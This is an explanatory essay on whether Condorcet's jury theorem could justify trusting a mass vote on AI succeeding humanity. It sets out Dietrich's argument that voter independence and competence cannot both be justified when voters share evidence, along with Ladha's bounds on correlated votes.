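# Can voter independence and competence both hold in a vote on AI succession when all voters share the same evidence?

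## What does the jury theorem promise about a vote on AI succession?

A jury theorem describes how the probability that a majority is correct depends on the number of voters. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first one in 1785. It assumes that voters judge independently of one another and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. If both assumptions hold, the majority of a large group is almost certainly right, even if each voter is only slightly more likely to be right than a coin toss. Scholars neglected the theorem for more than a century, until Duncan Black rediscovered it. It is now the technical core of the argument that democracies are good at finding correct answers, apart from being fair.

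Suppose a country, or the whole world, held a yes-or-no vote on whether AI should succeed humanity. Tens of millions of people would vote, perhaps billions. If they were independent and competent, as Condorcet's jury theorem assumes, the majority would almost never be wrong. But they would have learned most of what they know about AI from the same news reports and experts and the same few AI systems, so it is far from obvious that they could be both independent and competent.

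### Succession, and proposals to ask the public

AI succession means AI systems replacing humanity as the beings that hold and shape the future. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and reward), both expects it and welcomes it. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable because no government or organisation gives humanity a unified view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. He said the successors could be AI or humans augmented by AI, and that people can choose to see them as "our offspring". In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he recommends embracing AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Succession in this sense does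 not require killing anyone, and Clark (2023) reported in *Import AI 340*, a newsletter on AI research, that Sutton expects humanity could, with careful management, arrange a "comfortable retirement" for itself.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, hosts a podcast about how, in his words, to "define and create a worthy successor" to humanity. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended a symposium he organised in New York in September 2025. Some guests were willing to accept human extinction in exchange for such a successor. The former congressman Brad Carson told the guests that AI could remain "just a tool for us", and Faggella replied that most of those present disagreed.

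The computer scientist Stuart Russell is one of the opponents. He holds that human control is essential and that only provably beneficial AI systems are acceptable. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* he mentioned people who think the planet would be better off with intelligent machines in place of humans, and replied, "I disagree, we could take a vote on that."

Russell meant this as an aside, and no government or major organisation appears to have proposed a vote on succession itself. People have instead proposed requiring public consent for an earlier step, the building of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg Law's *Prince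 Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered the launch that October. Tens of thousands of people have signed the statement, which doesn't specify how to measure buy-in.

A petition called *We Did Not Consent* asks for citizen juries and "referendum-style processes" on whether and how to pursue artificial general intelligence. Calls for a worldwide referendum also circulate online. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, prefers a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the leading laboratories and national governments.

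Sutton, too, told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". That fits poorly with the first step of his own argument, because a binding world vote would need a common authority, which he thinks humanity lacks. Imagining such a vote means assuming that this authority exists and that the outcome is still open, since a vote would be unnecessary if the outcome were inevitable.

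### Condorcet's theorem

In the theorem's formal setting, an odd number of people choose between two alternatives, nobody abstains, and the majority wins. Exactly one alternative is correct, and theorists call the fact that determines which one the *state*. In a criminal trial, the state is whether the defendant committed the crime. In the succession vote, it is whatever makes it true that AI should succeed humanity, or that it should not.

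The most common form of the independence premise today is independence given the state, which means that once the correct answer is fixed, knowing how one person voted doesn't help predict how another voted. The competence premise is that, whichever answer is correct, all voters have the same probability of voting for it, and that probability is above one half. Together, these premises imply that the probability of a correct majority rises with the size of the group and tends to one as the group grows without bound.

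The words "given the state" matter because one answer is usually easier to recognise than the other, as Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*. If guilt is easier to detect than innocence, jurors will tend to be right together when the defendant is guilty and wrong together when the defendant is innocent, even if nothing links their votes except the fact they are trying to find. Holding fixed whether the defendant is guilty removes that link.

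It also makes the competence premise more demanding, because voters must be more likely to be right than wrong in both states. Someone who would vote against succession whatever the arguments were fails this premise, however sensible the "no" may be, because they would certainly be wrong if "yes" were correct. An electorate full of such voters would return the same verdict in either state.

Two further conditions usually go unstated. First, the question must have a correct answer that does not depend on how people vote. If a ballot asks what "should" happen, as the British one on EU membership did in 2016, whether it has such an answer depends on how one reads "should". Second, people must vote for the answer they believe correct rather than vote strategically.

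### Why large majorities come out right

*Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2012) compares votes to repeated tosses of a "predictor coin", whose shape depends on the state of the world so that it is always biased towards the truth. Let p be the chance that a toss is correct.

With three voters, the majority is right if two or all three of them are right, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.51 this is about 0.515, a small gain on a single voter. Adding two more voters to any odd-sized group raises the probability again, as long as p exceeds one half. The new pair can change the result only when the existing majority leads by one vote. In that case, two correct newcomers overturn a wrong majority, and two mistaken newcomers overturn a right one. The first outcome is p/(1 − p) times as likely as the second, and this ratio exceeds one whenever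 p exceeds one half.

The second conclusion follows from the law of large numbers. As the number of independent votes grows, the share that are correct approaches p. If p is above one half, that share eventually exceeds one half too, which makes the majority correct. Among n voters, the expected number of correct votes exceeds half by (p − ½)n, which grows in proportion to n. The standard deviation of that number is √(np(1 − p)), which grows only with the square root of n, so random variation becomes less likely to overturn the expected majority as n increases.

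With 100,000 voters at p = 0.51, the expected number of correct votes is 51,000 and the standard deviation is about 158. For the majority to be wrong, the number of correct votes would have to fall more than 1,000 below that, a shortfall of over six standard deviations. Dietrich and Spiekermann put the probability of a correct majority at about 0.99999999987, which means roughly one wrong decision in eight billion. Smaller groups are much less reliable at the same competence. The probability of being right is 0.51 for a single voter, 0.58 for a group of 101, 0.74 for a citizens' assembly of 1,001, and 0.98 for a group of 10,001. In a national referendum with 50 million voters, even p = 0.501 would be more than enough, since the expected lead would be about fourteen standard deviations.

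By the same arithmetic, if each voter is right with probability 0.49, the majority of 100,000 is wrong with probability 0.99999999987. A larger electorate amplifies whatever lean the voters have, so the theorem is reassuring only to someone who already knows which way they lean.

The theorem's premise of equally competent voters does not hold in any real electorate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that if voters are competent on average, the probability that the majority is right still approaches certainty as the electorate grows, even if many individuals are incompetent. But adding voters no longer always makes the majority more reliable, because new voters who are much less competent than the existing ones can make it less reliable, in bad cases no better than a fair coin. A very large electorate could therefore still be almost certainly right about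 AI succession, but the theorem would no longer show that extending the vote to more people always helps.

### Has anyone used the theorem this way?

Apparently no one has applied Condorcet's jury theorem to AI succession or to a decision on superintelligence, only to much smaller questions. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) lists uses of the theorem in AI safety, robustness and ethics. Some researchers combine the outputs of several classifiers by majority vote, for example to detect colon cancer in tissue images. Others ask whether an AI system trained on crowdsourced moral judgments could acquire moral expertise, or whether language models preserve the qualities that make democratic decisions attractive. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) extends the theorem to people who consult more than one AI system.

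The nearest published case is *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, in which Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask whether the people affected or experts in ethics should choose the norms that AI systems follow. They consider Condorcet's theorem as a reason to prefer the people, but they are doubtful because real cases almost never satisfy its premises. Weaker versions of the theorem exist, but they write that supporters of a democratic procedure would have to show that even the weaker premises hold for the decision being made. They add that anyone relying on the theorem must assume there are objective facts about the norms, while part of the motive for letting the people choose was uncertainty about whether such facts exist.

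Another of their objections is that believers in rule by experts can use the theorem too, with an electorate of experts only. For example, a panel of 101 people, each right with probability 0.7, would reach a correct majority with probability above 0.9999. That is less than the figure for 100,000 voters at 0.51, but the difference is too small to matter when choosing a procedure. The theorem gives a reason to trust a large and slightly competent public, but very little reason to trust it over a small and competent panel. A case for a referendum on succession would need something else, such as people's right to a say in their own replacement.

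Applying the theorem to a succession vote is therefore an inference from general mathematics, and no published analysis of such a vote supports it. Dietrich and Spiekermann observe that if the theorem described real democracies, those democracies would be essentially infallible whenever they chose between two options by simple majority. They plainly are not, so at least one of the theorem's premises must be false in practice, and Dietrich and Spiekermann blame independence.

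### What a secret ballot secures

Independence can seem easier to arrange than competence, because voting procedures can secure *causal* independence between votes. If each voter marks a secret ballot alone, and no results are released until every polling station has closed, nobody's vote can influence anybody else's. This holds even if months of argument about AI beforehand have shaped what voters think.

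The theorem instead needs *probabilistic* independence, which means that learning how one person voted does not change the probability that another voted correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to infer this from the fact that voters don't influence one another. The inference fails because of common causes, meaning anything that influences the votes of two or more people, such as a news report they all saw.

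Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate this with a government that asks a group of economists towards the end of 2007, as the American housing market starts to drop, whether a recession is imminent. The government prevents the economists from communicating and adopts the majority view. However, they all read the same public data. If the data make the banks look much healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will wrongly predict growth. Shared theory can also lead them into the same error, for instance if they all assume that the prices of certain credit default swaps are largely unrelated. Even factors that aren't evidence can have this effect. If the economists judge badly when they have headaches, and the weather is giving everyone a headache, their votes will be correlated. Consulting more economists doesn't solve these problems, because the new ones read the same data and are exposed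 to the same weather.

The succession vote has the same structure. Suppose two strangers who have never communicated both watched the same interview with an AI researcher, and that "no" is the correct answer. If one of them voted "yes", that is some evidence that the interview misled its viewers, which raises the probability that the other also voted "yes". Their votes are therefore not independent given the state, even though neither person influenced the other and the ballot was secret.

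This kind of dependence usually makes voters more likely to be right or wrong together. The standard measure is the correlation ρ, which runs from 0 for voters whose successes are unrelated to 1 for voters who are always right or wrong together. For two voters who are each right with probability p, ρ = (P(both right) − p²) / (p(1 − p)). At p = 0.51, two independent voters are both right with probability 0.2601, which gives ρ = 0. If they are always right or wrong together, they are both right with probability 0.51, which gives ρ = 1.

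If the correlation between votes were 1 across the whole electorate, the 100,000 voters would behave as a single voter, and their majority would be right with probability 0.51 instead of 0.99999999987. Real electorates lie between full independence and perfect correlation. We can restore independence formally by holding fixed the common causes as well as the state, which means considering only votes cast after that particular interview and in that climate of opinion. But, as Franz Dietrich argued in 2008, this puts the competence premise in doubt.

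## Why can the two premises not be justified together?

Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, starts with a defence of both premises that looks convincing. A panel of judges must convict or acquit a defendant. The evidence may mislead them, as when an innocent defendant shouts "I am guilty" to protect the real murderer. But such cases are rare, so across all criminal trials each judge is right more often than wrong, and is therefore competent. The judges tend to agree because they have seen the same evidence and deliberated together. But given that evidence and deliberation, nothing else links their votes as long as they don't look at each other's ballots, so the judges are also independent.

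The mistake is to use "probability" in two senses. The argument for competence is about how often a judge is right over many trials, while the argument for independence is about a single trial with its particular evidence. Dietrich accepts each argument separately but concludes that they cannot be combined, because the theorem needs both premises to hold for the same probabilities.

### What belongs to a decision problem

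Dietrich keeps the two meanings apart by describing a *decision problem* as a pair consisting of the state, which determines the correct answer, and the *circumstances* in which people vote. The circumstances are all the common causes of the votes. Many of these causes are evidence, such as fingerprints, a witness's report, or what the judges said while deliberating, but others are not, such as the weather that gave the economists headaches.

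The decision problem excludes private causes, which affect only one person's vote. For example, one judge may have slept badly, and another may not have been listening when the witness spoke. Such differences make a vote uncertain even once the problem is given. If the description of the problem included all of them, every vote would be certain.

Dietrich's examples come from courts, but the same sorting works for a vote on AI succession. The circumstances include news reports that many voters read, public statements by well-known researchers, and chatbots' answers to questions about the arguments. They also include the ballot wording, since the same people could answer differently if asked about giving up control than if asked about welcoming successors. A voter's headache on polling day is a private cause, but an argument between a married couple is a common cause if both vote.

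### A single problem

Dietrich's *fixed-problem* theorem takes both the state and the circumstances as given. Let pᵢ be voter i's *specific competence*, the probability that the voter picks the correct answer on this particular problem with its particular evidence. If the votes are independent and the average of the pᵢ approaches a value above one half as the electorate grows, then the probability of a correct majority approaches one.

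Votes are independent once we hold fixed everything that influenced more than one voter. Dietrich bases this on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that things that do not affect one another are probabilistically independent once we hold their common causes fixed. For example, coughing and tiredness tend to occur together because flu produces both. If flu is their only common cause, then among people who all have flu, those who cough are just as likely to be tired as those who don't.

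This clears up an old disagreement about whether discussion before a vote undermines independence. The philosopher John Rawls and others held that it does. Jeremy Waldron and others replied that it doesn't, provided people are alone when they vote. According to Dietrich, both sides were right because they had different probabilities in mind. Discussion links the votes as long as we leave open how it went, but not once we fix how it went. Years of public argument about AI would therefore not threaten independence in this version of the theorem, provided the list of fixed causes is complete. If the list left out one widely shared video, that video would still link its viewers' votes, as the interview linked those of the two strangers.

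Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) proved in *Independent Opinions?* that opinions which don't influence each other are always independent given their common causes, but can become dependent when the state is fixed as well. Suppose two suspects will meet if and only if both leave home at noon. Two agents each watch one suspect and judge whether the meeting will happen. Given that there is no meeting, if the first agent expects one, the first suspect must have left home and the second must have stayed in, so we can predict the second agent's judgment. The agents' opinions have no common cause, but fixing the state links them because what each agent saw helps determine whether the suspects meet.

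The succession vote would have this structure if the correct answer depended on what individual voters privately want, for instance if succession were right only if enough people would be content with it. If the answer doesn't depend on voters' private wants, holding the problem fixed does secure independence.

The competence premise is hard to justify in the fixed-problem version. Suppose the reports, the experts and the chatbots all lean towards "yes", so that each voter has a 0.9 chance of voting "yes". An observer could learn this from opinion polls, for example. The voters' specific competence is then 0.9 if succession is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. With 100,000 voters, "yes" almost certainly wins in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the observer must know whether the evidence is *misleading*, meaning that it points most people to the wrong answer, and one can hardly know that without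 knowing the right answer. Dietrich remarks that checking the competence premise for one specific problem might be even harder than finding the answer.

### How little is left to chance

Fixing the problem also removes most of the randomness on which the theorem depends. Once we fix the common causes, a person's vote can vary only with private causes. If all the evidence is shared, the remaining private causes are things like sleep and hunger, which may not matter much. They would not affect a perfectly rational voter, who changes beliefs only in response to evidence. Dietrich concludes that such a voter is certain to vote one way or the other, so specific competence is either 1 or 0. He concedes that this may make the fixed-problem version less attractive, although fixing the problem is what guarantees independence.

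Real voters would still disagree about AI succession, but much of their disagreement would come from lasting differences between them, such as their schooling. Dietrich treats these differences as fixed background facts that do not vary by chance from vote to vote. Suppose that, because of their backgrounds, 60% of voters conclude "yes" from the shared evidence and 40% conclude "no", with hardly any chance involved. If "yes" is correct, pᵢ is close to 1 for the larger group and close to 0 for the smaller one, so the average is about 0.6.

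That average is the share of voters who will get it right. Assuming that average competence exceeds one half is then the same as assuming that the majority is right, so a theorem that starts from this assumption can't give anyone a reason to believe it. The size of the electorate also adds very little support. A random sample of a few thousand people would have shown the same split, and a billion more voters would add no new evidence about whether AI should succeed humanity.

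### A problem drawn from a class

Dietrich's *variable-problem* theorem treats the decision problem as a random draw from a *reference class*, such as all criminal trials. This approach is natural for someone deciding whether to write majority rule into a constitution, because they care how the rule will perform over all future decisions. The state varies from one problem to the next, so the independence premise becomes independence given the state.

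The competence premise now concerns *general competence*, which is a voter's probability of being right averaged over the whole class. If the class contains N problems and each is equally likely to come up, then

general competence = (specific competence on problem 1 + … + specific competence on problem N) / N.

This average can exceed one half even if nearly everyone is wrong on some of the problems. Dietrich expects it to exceed one half for most voters in any natural class, because circumstances are usually not misleading. Strictly, the average must exceed one half in each state separately, but his reasoning is the same for both states.

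This time independence fails. Dietrich asks us to imagine learning which alternative is correct and that the first 99 of 100 voters chose wrongly. We would infer that the circumstances are probably misleading, and therefore that the last voter probably chose wrongly too. If the votes were independent given the state, we could infer nothing about the hundredth vote from the 99 errors.

A single error can be enough to make the next voter more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose that, whichever answer is correct, three quarters of the problems in the class come with sound evidence, on which each voter is right with probability 0.9. The other quarter come with misleading evidence, on which each voter is right with probability 0.1. General competence is then 0.70, above one half. If we then learn that one voter was wrong, the probability that the evidence is misleading rises from 0.25 to 0.75,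 since 0.25 × 0.9 is three times 0.75 × 0.1. The probability that the next voter is right falls from 0.70 to 0.30, and after 99 errors it is 0.10. The correlation ρ between any two voters is about 0.57.

The same thing would happen in a succession vote. Suppose "no" is the correct answer, and 99 of the first 100 cities to report have voted "yes". Nobody would expect the last city to vote "no", because its residents read the same reports and asked the same chatbots.

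When the problem varies, we know that the voters are not independent. Dietrich considers this failure more severe, in one respect, than the failure of the fixed-problem version, in which we don't know whether the voters are competent.

### Taking one premise from each version

The two defensible premises, independence given the problem and general competence, are consistent and often both true, but no jury theorem follows from them. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2012) shows this with an example in which economists predict recessions. Half of the problems are easy, and each economist gets these right with probability 0.99. The other half are difficult, and each economist gets these right with probability 0.49. General competence is therefore 0.74. Given the problem, the economists' errors are independent.

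On easy problems almost any group is right. On difficult problems each voter is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, so the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong, for the reason given earlier about voters who are right with probability 0.49. A panel of 101 economists is right about 0.42 of the time on difficult problems and 0.71 of the time over the whole class. The overall figure falls to 0.63 for a panel of 1,001, 0.51 for 10,001 and 0.50 for 100,000. A government would do better to ask a single economist than any of these panels. The voters in this example are highly competent in the general sense and independent once the problem is held fixed, yet consulting more of them makes the majority less reliable.

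### An observer who must decide whether to trust the result

So far the probabilities have described how voters and problems actually behave. Dietrich also considers what a social planner should believe, such as when an official must decide whether to act on the majority's view. Here, the probability that a voter is right measures the planner's confidence in that voter. A planner who thinks someone is a genius will assign a probability close to 1, even if that person has poor judgment. Dietrich therefore suggests calling this trust in the voters rather than competence.

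The planner knows neither the correct answer nor all the circumstances, so the planner's uncertainty resembles that in the variable-problem version. The planner may reasonably trust each voter, but independence fails because any sign that some voters were wrong should lower the planner's confidence in the others. A planner who was certain about the whole problem would avoid this difficulty, but would already know the correct answer and not need the vote.

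Suppose an official has no prior view on succession and believes that the evidence on such questions is sound three times out of four. With the same figures for voters as before, one "yes" from a randomly chosen voter should raise the official's confidence in "yes" from 0.50 to 0.70. A "yes" from 90% of a billion voters should raise it only to 0.75. The remaining doubt is whether the shared evidence is misleading, and more votes based on it can't settle that. Under Condorcet's theorem, the official's confidence would have been practically 1.

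The voters are in no better position than the official. In economists' models of voting, the probabilities represent voters' own beliefs about the problem and about each other, and the independence premise applies to each voter's private information. Dietrich advises the same caution about independence in these models. A voter deciding how far to defer to the others on AI succession has reason to consider that their information may come from the same sources.

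### Many facts or few

Later work generalises the argument. Instead of choosing between fixing everything and fixing nothing, we can ask what happens when we fix any given set of facts. Independence then means independence given those facts, and competence means being more likely right than wrong whatever those facts turn out to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the result as a dilemma. Independence is plausible only if we fix many facts, ideally all the common causes. Competence is plausible only if we fix few, ideally none. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in their handbook chapter, compare the three most common choices in roughly this way:

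| Facts we fix | Independence | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| None | Implausible: the state and the other common causes all link the votes | Plausible over a broad class of problems |
| The state | Implausible: shared evidence and other common causes still link the votes | Plausible over a broad class, if voters do better than chance in both states |
| The state and all common causes | Plausible | Implausible: it fails on every problem with misleading evidence |

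The middle row is the classical premise, which holds only in an unusual kind of case. According to Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, the state would have to be the latest common cause of all the votes, with nothing shared between it and the voters. In a courtroom, a shared body of evidence comes between them, and most of what anyone has read or heard about AI would do the same in a succession vote.

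Dietrich's fixed-problem theorem requires voters to be competent only on the problem they actually face, and we don't know whether they are. The competence premise in the bottom row requires them to be competent on every problem that might have arisen, including those with false confessions and faulty data, and they almost certainly are not.

Fixing only some of the facts doesn't help much. Suppose we fix the state and the news coverage but leave open what the chatbots told people. The chatbots still link the votes, so independence fails. Competence is already in doubt, because some of the coverage that voters might have seen would have misled most of them. Each further fact we fix removes one source of dependence, but it also divides the reference class into smaller parts. People are probably right more often than wrong across all yes-or-no questions, but they are probably wrong more often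 than right on the questions where every prominent expert happened to be mistaken.

Still, the two premises don't contradict each other. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* attributes the tension to realistic decision problems, in which common causes are everywhere and some of them mislead. It mentions a possible exception for people who each produce their own new evidence, such as doctors who each test the same patient for a virus. But even the doctors could all be wrong together if something in the patient's physiology made every test unreliable.

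### True premises without a justification

Both premises can be true of a single vote, although Dietrich's title could suggest otherwise. Suppose people vote on AI succession by secret ballot, and their shared evidence happens to point to the correct answer, so that each has a 0.6 chance of getting it right. Once we fix the problem, the votes are independent and the voters are competent, so both premises of the fixed-problem theorem are true and the majority of a large electorate is almost certain to be right.

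Suppose instead that the other answer is correct, but the reports, expert statements, chatbot answers and ballot wording are the same. People vote as before, and the same side wins by the same margin, but this time it is wrong. Nothing in the campaign or the count distinguishes the two cases, so the count alone can't justify believing that the winning side is right. Dietrich writes of the fixed-problem version that competence is "not known to hold".

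One could reply that this is a fault in our knowledge and not in the vote, since a referendum can be reliable even if nobody can prove it, just as a thermometer can be accurate before anyone has checked it. This reply is mistaken for the variable-problem version. If some problems in a class mislead most people, votes across that class are correlated whatever anyone knows about them. The reply is correct for the fixed-problem version but achieves little. People cite Condorcet's theorem to give those who don't know the answer a reason to accept the majority's answer, and a premise that they could confirm only by knowing the answer can't give them that reason.

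It would be different if they had another way to find out that the voters are competent. Critics often object that jury theorems refer to quantities nobody knows, and Dietrich and Spiekermann answer in their handbook chapter that one needs to know only an inequality, not exact values. That answer is fair for general competence, where a rough sense of how often people are right may be enough, but it helps less with specific competence. In the earlier example, the observer knew that the figure was either 0.9 or 0.1 but not which, and so did not know whether the inequality held.

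Perhaps the vote itself provides evidence of the voters' competence. *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence* (Romeijn and Atkinson, 2009) compares a jury of 10 that convicts unanimously with a jury of 100 that convicts by 56 votes to 44. If all jurors have the same known competence, only the absolute margin matters, so the larger jury's verdict is more convincing because its margin is 12 rather than 10. Romeijn and Atkinson find this odd, since unanimity suggests that the case was easy and a close vote suggests that it was hard. They therefore treat competence as unknown and use the votes to help estimate it. On their formula, the unanimous jury is right with probability 0.9995 and the divided jury with probability about 0.88.

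However, they assume from the start that the jurors are not incompetent, by treating every level of competence between one half and 1 as equally likely. If we let competence lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the result no longer holds. Ten votes for guilt are then just as likely to come from ten people whom the evidence has misled about an innocent defendant as from ten people who have recognised a guilty one. Someone who thought guilt and innocence equally likely before the vote should still think so afterwards. A landslide for or against AI succession would show that the evidence pushed voters strongly in one direction. The size of the landslide would not help us judge whether that direction was right unless we had already decided to trust the evidence.

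Another approach is to inspect what went into the vote, such as how honest the campaign was. In *Does this democracy work?*, Williams (2025) argues that this is circular, because we need to know that the vote was reliable to know that the decision was correct, and we can't check the vote's reliability without already knowing that the decision was correct. He credits the philosopher David Estlund with seeing part of this problem in 1993. Estlund's worry was that nobody can establish publicly whether real voters fall below Condorcet's threshold of one half without independent access to the truth, not that they do fall below it.

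Williams applies the point to the 2016 Brexit referendum. Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann argued that misleading campaign claims, such as the inflated figure for the cost of EU membership, may have led voters to the wrong decision. Williams agrees that known falsehoods are a reason to doubt the result when many people believed them. But rebuttals may have cancelled out their effect, or the falsehoods may have accidentally pushed mistaken voters towards the correct answer. Without knowing which answer was correct, nobody can tell whether the falsehoods changed the result. A succession campaign full of exaggerated claims about AI would leave people with the same uncertainty, and so would a scrupulously honest one, because honest experts can all make the same mistake.

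Williams suggests a way to make progress despite the circularity, drawn from the history of thermometers. Chemists needed an accurate thermometer to establish the temperature of boiling water, but they needed a known temperature to test a thermometer. They gradually corrected each against the other. When they noticed that the boiling point was less constant than they had believed, they switched to the temperature of steam and built better instruments. Researchers could similarly check their judgments of elections against their judgments of how the resulting decisions turned out, and revise both.

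This takes repeated trials and people who can still learn from them. A country can look back on a series of elections, but a vote on AI succession has no predecessors. If people carried out a "yes", they might no longer be in charge of correcting it later.

Dietrich ends with a different suggestion, which is to lower the standard of correctness. We could call a decision correct if the information available to the voters as a whole justifies it. A jury that acquits a guilty defendant for lack of proof is then correct. Under this standard, it is much more plausible that large majorities are nearly certain to be correct, since a decision based on misleading evidence can still count as correct. Goodin and Spiekermann, in *An epistemic theory of democracy*, also look for interpretations of the premises under which jury theorems apply more widely.

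Under the lower standard, a vote on AI succession would instead be about whether the evidence available on polling day supports handing the future over to AI. Even if voters were almost always right about that, the handover could still be a mistake.

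## How much correlation between voters can majority rule tolerate?

Dietrich's dilemma arises because Condorcet's theorem requires full independence, and voters who share evidence are not fully independent. A theorem that allowed some correlation could keep the plausible premise, general competence, and require only that voters not be right or wrong together too often. The political economist Krishna Ladha took this approach long before Dietrich's paper, in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (1991). He published the work in 1992 and followed it with papers in 1993 and 1995.

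In this work, p can stand for general competence and ρ for the correlation between two voters' successes over the same class of problems. Both numbers then refer to the same probabilities, so we don't have to combine premises that hold in different senses. But large electorates are no longer almost infallible, and we need to know something about ρ.

### The limit on correlation

Ladha derived a condition under which a majority still does better than the average voter. It rests on a lower bound, which Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, restate as follows. If n voters have average competence p, then

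P(correct majority) ≥ d² / (σ² + d²),

where d = n(p − ½) and σ² is the variance of the number of correct votes.

Here d is the amount by which the expected number of correct votes exceeds half, and σ² is the variance of that number. The majority can be wrong only if the number of correct votes falls at least d below its expected value. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability of this is at most σ²/(σ² + d²), whatever the distribution. The majority is therefore right with probability at least d²/(σ² + d²).

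Correlation affects the bound through σ². If all voters are equally competent and every pair has correlation ρ, then σ² = np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ). When voters are independent, d² grows faster than σ² as the electorate grows, so the bound approaches one and Condorcet's conclusion follows. If ρ is positive and stays fixed, σ² grows as fast as d², so the expected lead never outgrows the random variation.

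Even very small correlations can matter. The 100,000 independent voters from earlier, with p = 0.51, had an expected lead of 1,000, which was over six standard deviations. If ρ is just 0.001, the standard deviation rises to about 1,590, more than the lead itself. The bound falls from 0.98 to 0.28, and if the number of correct votes roughly follows a bell curve, the majority is right with probability about 0.74 instead of near certainty. Such a correlation would be hard to notice by looking at pairs of voters, because any two would both be right with probability 0.2603 rather than 0.2601.

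As n grows, the bound approaches (p − ½)² / (ρp(1 − p) + (p − ½)²). This is at least p, the reliability of one voter, exactly when

ρ ≤ (p − ½)² / p².

The right-hand side is about 0.0004 for p = 0.51, 0.028 for p = 0.6 and 0.11 for p = 0.75, and it stays below 0.25 even for nearly infallible voters. Condorcet's theorem is most impressive when it shows that a crowd of barely competent voters will almost always reach the right answer, but the bound allows hardly any correlation between such voters. If people are right about questions like AI succession only slightly more often than a coin toss, almost any influence that reaches all of them will push the correlation between their votes above the limit.

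### Free speech and opposite errors

Free speech appears in Ladha's title because it can keep correlations low. People who hear rival views are less likely to all make the same mistake. Some groups may also tend to be right when others are wrong, which makes the correlation between their votes negative. The bound depends on the average correlation over all pairs of voters, so negative correlations between groups can offset positive ones within them.

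Suppose half the electorate follows one set of media and half follows another. On half of all problems, members of the first audience are each right with probability 0.9 and members of the second with probability 0.3. On the other half, these figures are reversed. Each voter's overall competence is therefore 0.6. A large electorate drawn from only one audience would be right just half the time, because its members' votes have a correlation of 0.375 with each other. But the correlation between members of different audiences is −0.375, so the average is zero. In the combined electorate, about 60% of votes are correct on every problem, so the majority is almost always right even though most of one audience is wrong each time. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, credit Ladha with showing that such gains are possible even when some voters are poorly informed.

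Arrhenius and Markström describe a more extreme case, in which exactly 51 of 101 voters are right on every problem, with the 51 chosen at random each time. Each voter's competence is only 0.505, yet the majority is never wrong. If the voters were independent, the majority would be right about 54% of the time. The difference comes from a correlation of −0.01 between every pair of voters. The number of correct votes never varies, so σ² is zero and the bound is exactly one. Arrhenius and Markström mistakenly offer this as a case where the bound falls towards zero as the group grows.

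In a large electorate, however, free speech can bring the average correlation down to about zero, but no further. Among n voters with equal competence, the average cannot be lower than −1/(n − 1), since σ² can't be negative. It also matters what the rival groups disagree about. If enthusiasts and opponents of AI succession both accepted the same false claim about what AI systems are like, their audiences could argue fiercely and still be wrong together.

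### Interchangeable voters

Ladha's 1993 theorem starts by assuming that voters are *exchangeable*, rather than by limiting ρ. This means that the probability of any pattern of right and wrong votes depends only on how many votes are right, not on who cast them. For two voters, Ann and Bob, it must be just as likely that Ann is right and Bob wrong as the reverse. Their votes can still be correlated. The assumption ignores lasting differences between people, but it can still hold if we treat the voters as drawn at random from the population.

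Bruno de Finetti proved that the votes in any unlimited exchangeable sequence behave as if chance first picked a number between 0 and 1, and each voter were then independently right with that probability. According to Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, we can interpret this number as a common source of information. In the terms used here, it is specific competence, and its average is p. The theorem therefore rests on the two premises that Dietrich considered defensible, general competence and independence given the problem.

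The correlation between voters equals the variance of specific competence divided by p(1 − p), so voters are correlated to the extent that they do better on some problems than on others. On each problem, the majority of a large electorate is almost certainly right if specific competence is above one half and almost certainly wrong if it is below. The limiting reliability, which is the probability of a correct majority as the electorate grows without bound, is therefore the share of problems on which specific competence exceeds one half.

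Ladha used this framework to show that, under broad conditions, a majority can still do better than a single voter. According to Braha and de Aguiar, the majority's advantage shrinks as correlation rises. Dietrich and Spiekermann later proved a simpler and more general version of Ladha's result.

Two examples from the previous section show that the amount of correlation alone doesn't determine whether a majority does better than a single voter. When a quarter of the problems came with misleading evidence, p was 0.70 and ρ was 0.57. That correlation is seven times what the limit allows, and the bound guarantees a reliability of only 0.25. The majority of a large group is still right 0.75 of the time, more often than a single voter. The economists who predicted recessions had a lower correlation, about 0.32, yet a large panel of them did worse than a single economist.

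The economists' majority did badly because their accuracy fell below one half on many problems, even though it fell only just below. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves a related result for any group of problem-solvers. Shared causes of error keep the error rate of majority voting above some fixed level, however large the group, exactly when they can push the group's accuracy below chance. If evidence about AI sometimes made people less accurate but never worse than a coin toss, it could correlate their votes and the majority in a large group would still almost certainly be right.

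### Votes drawn from an urn

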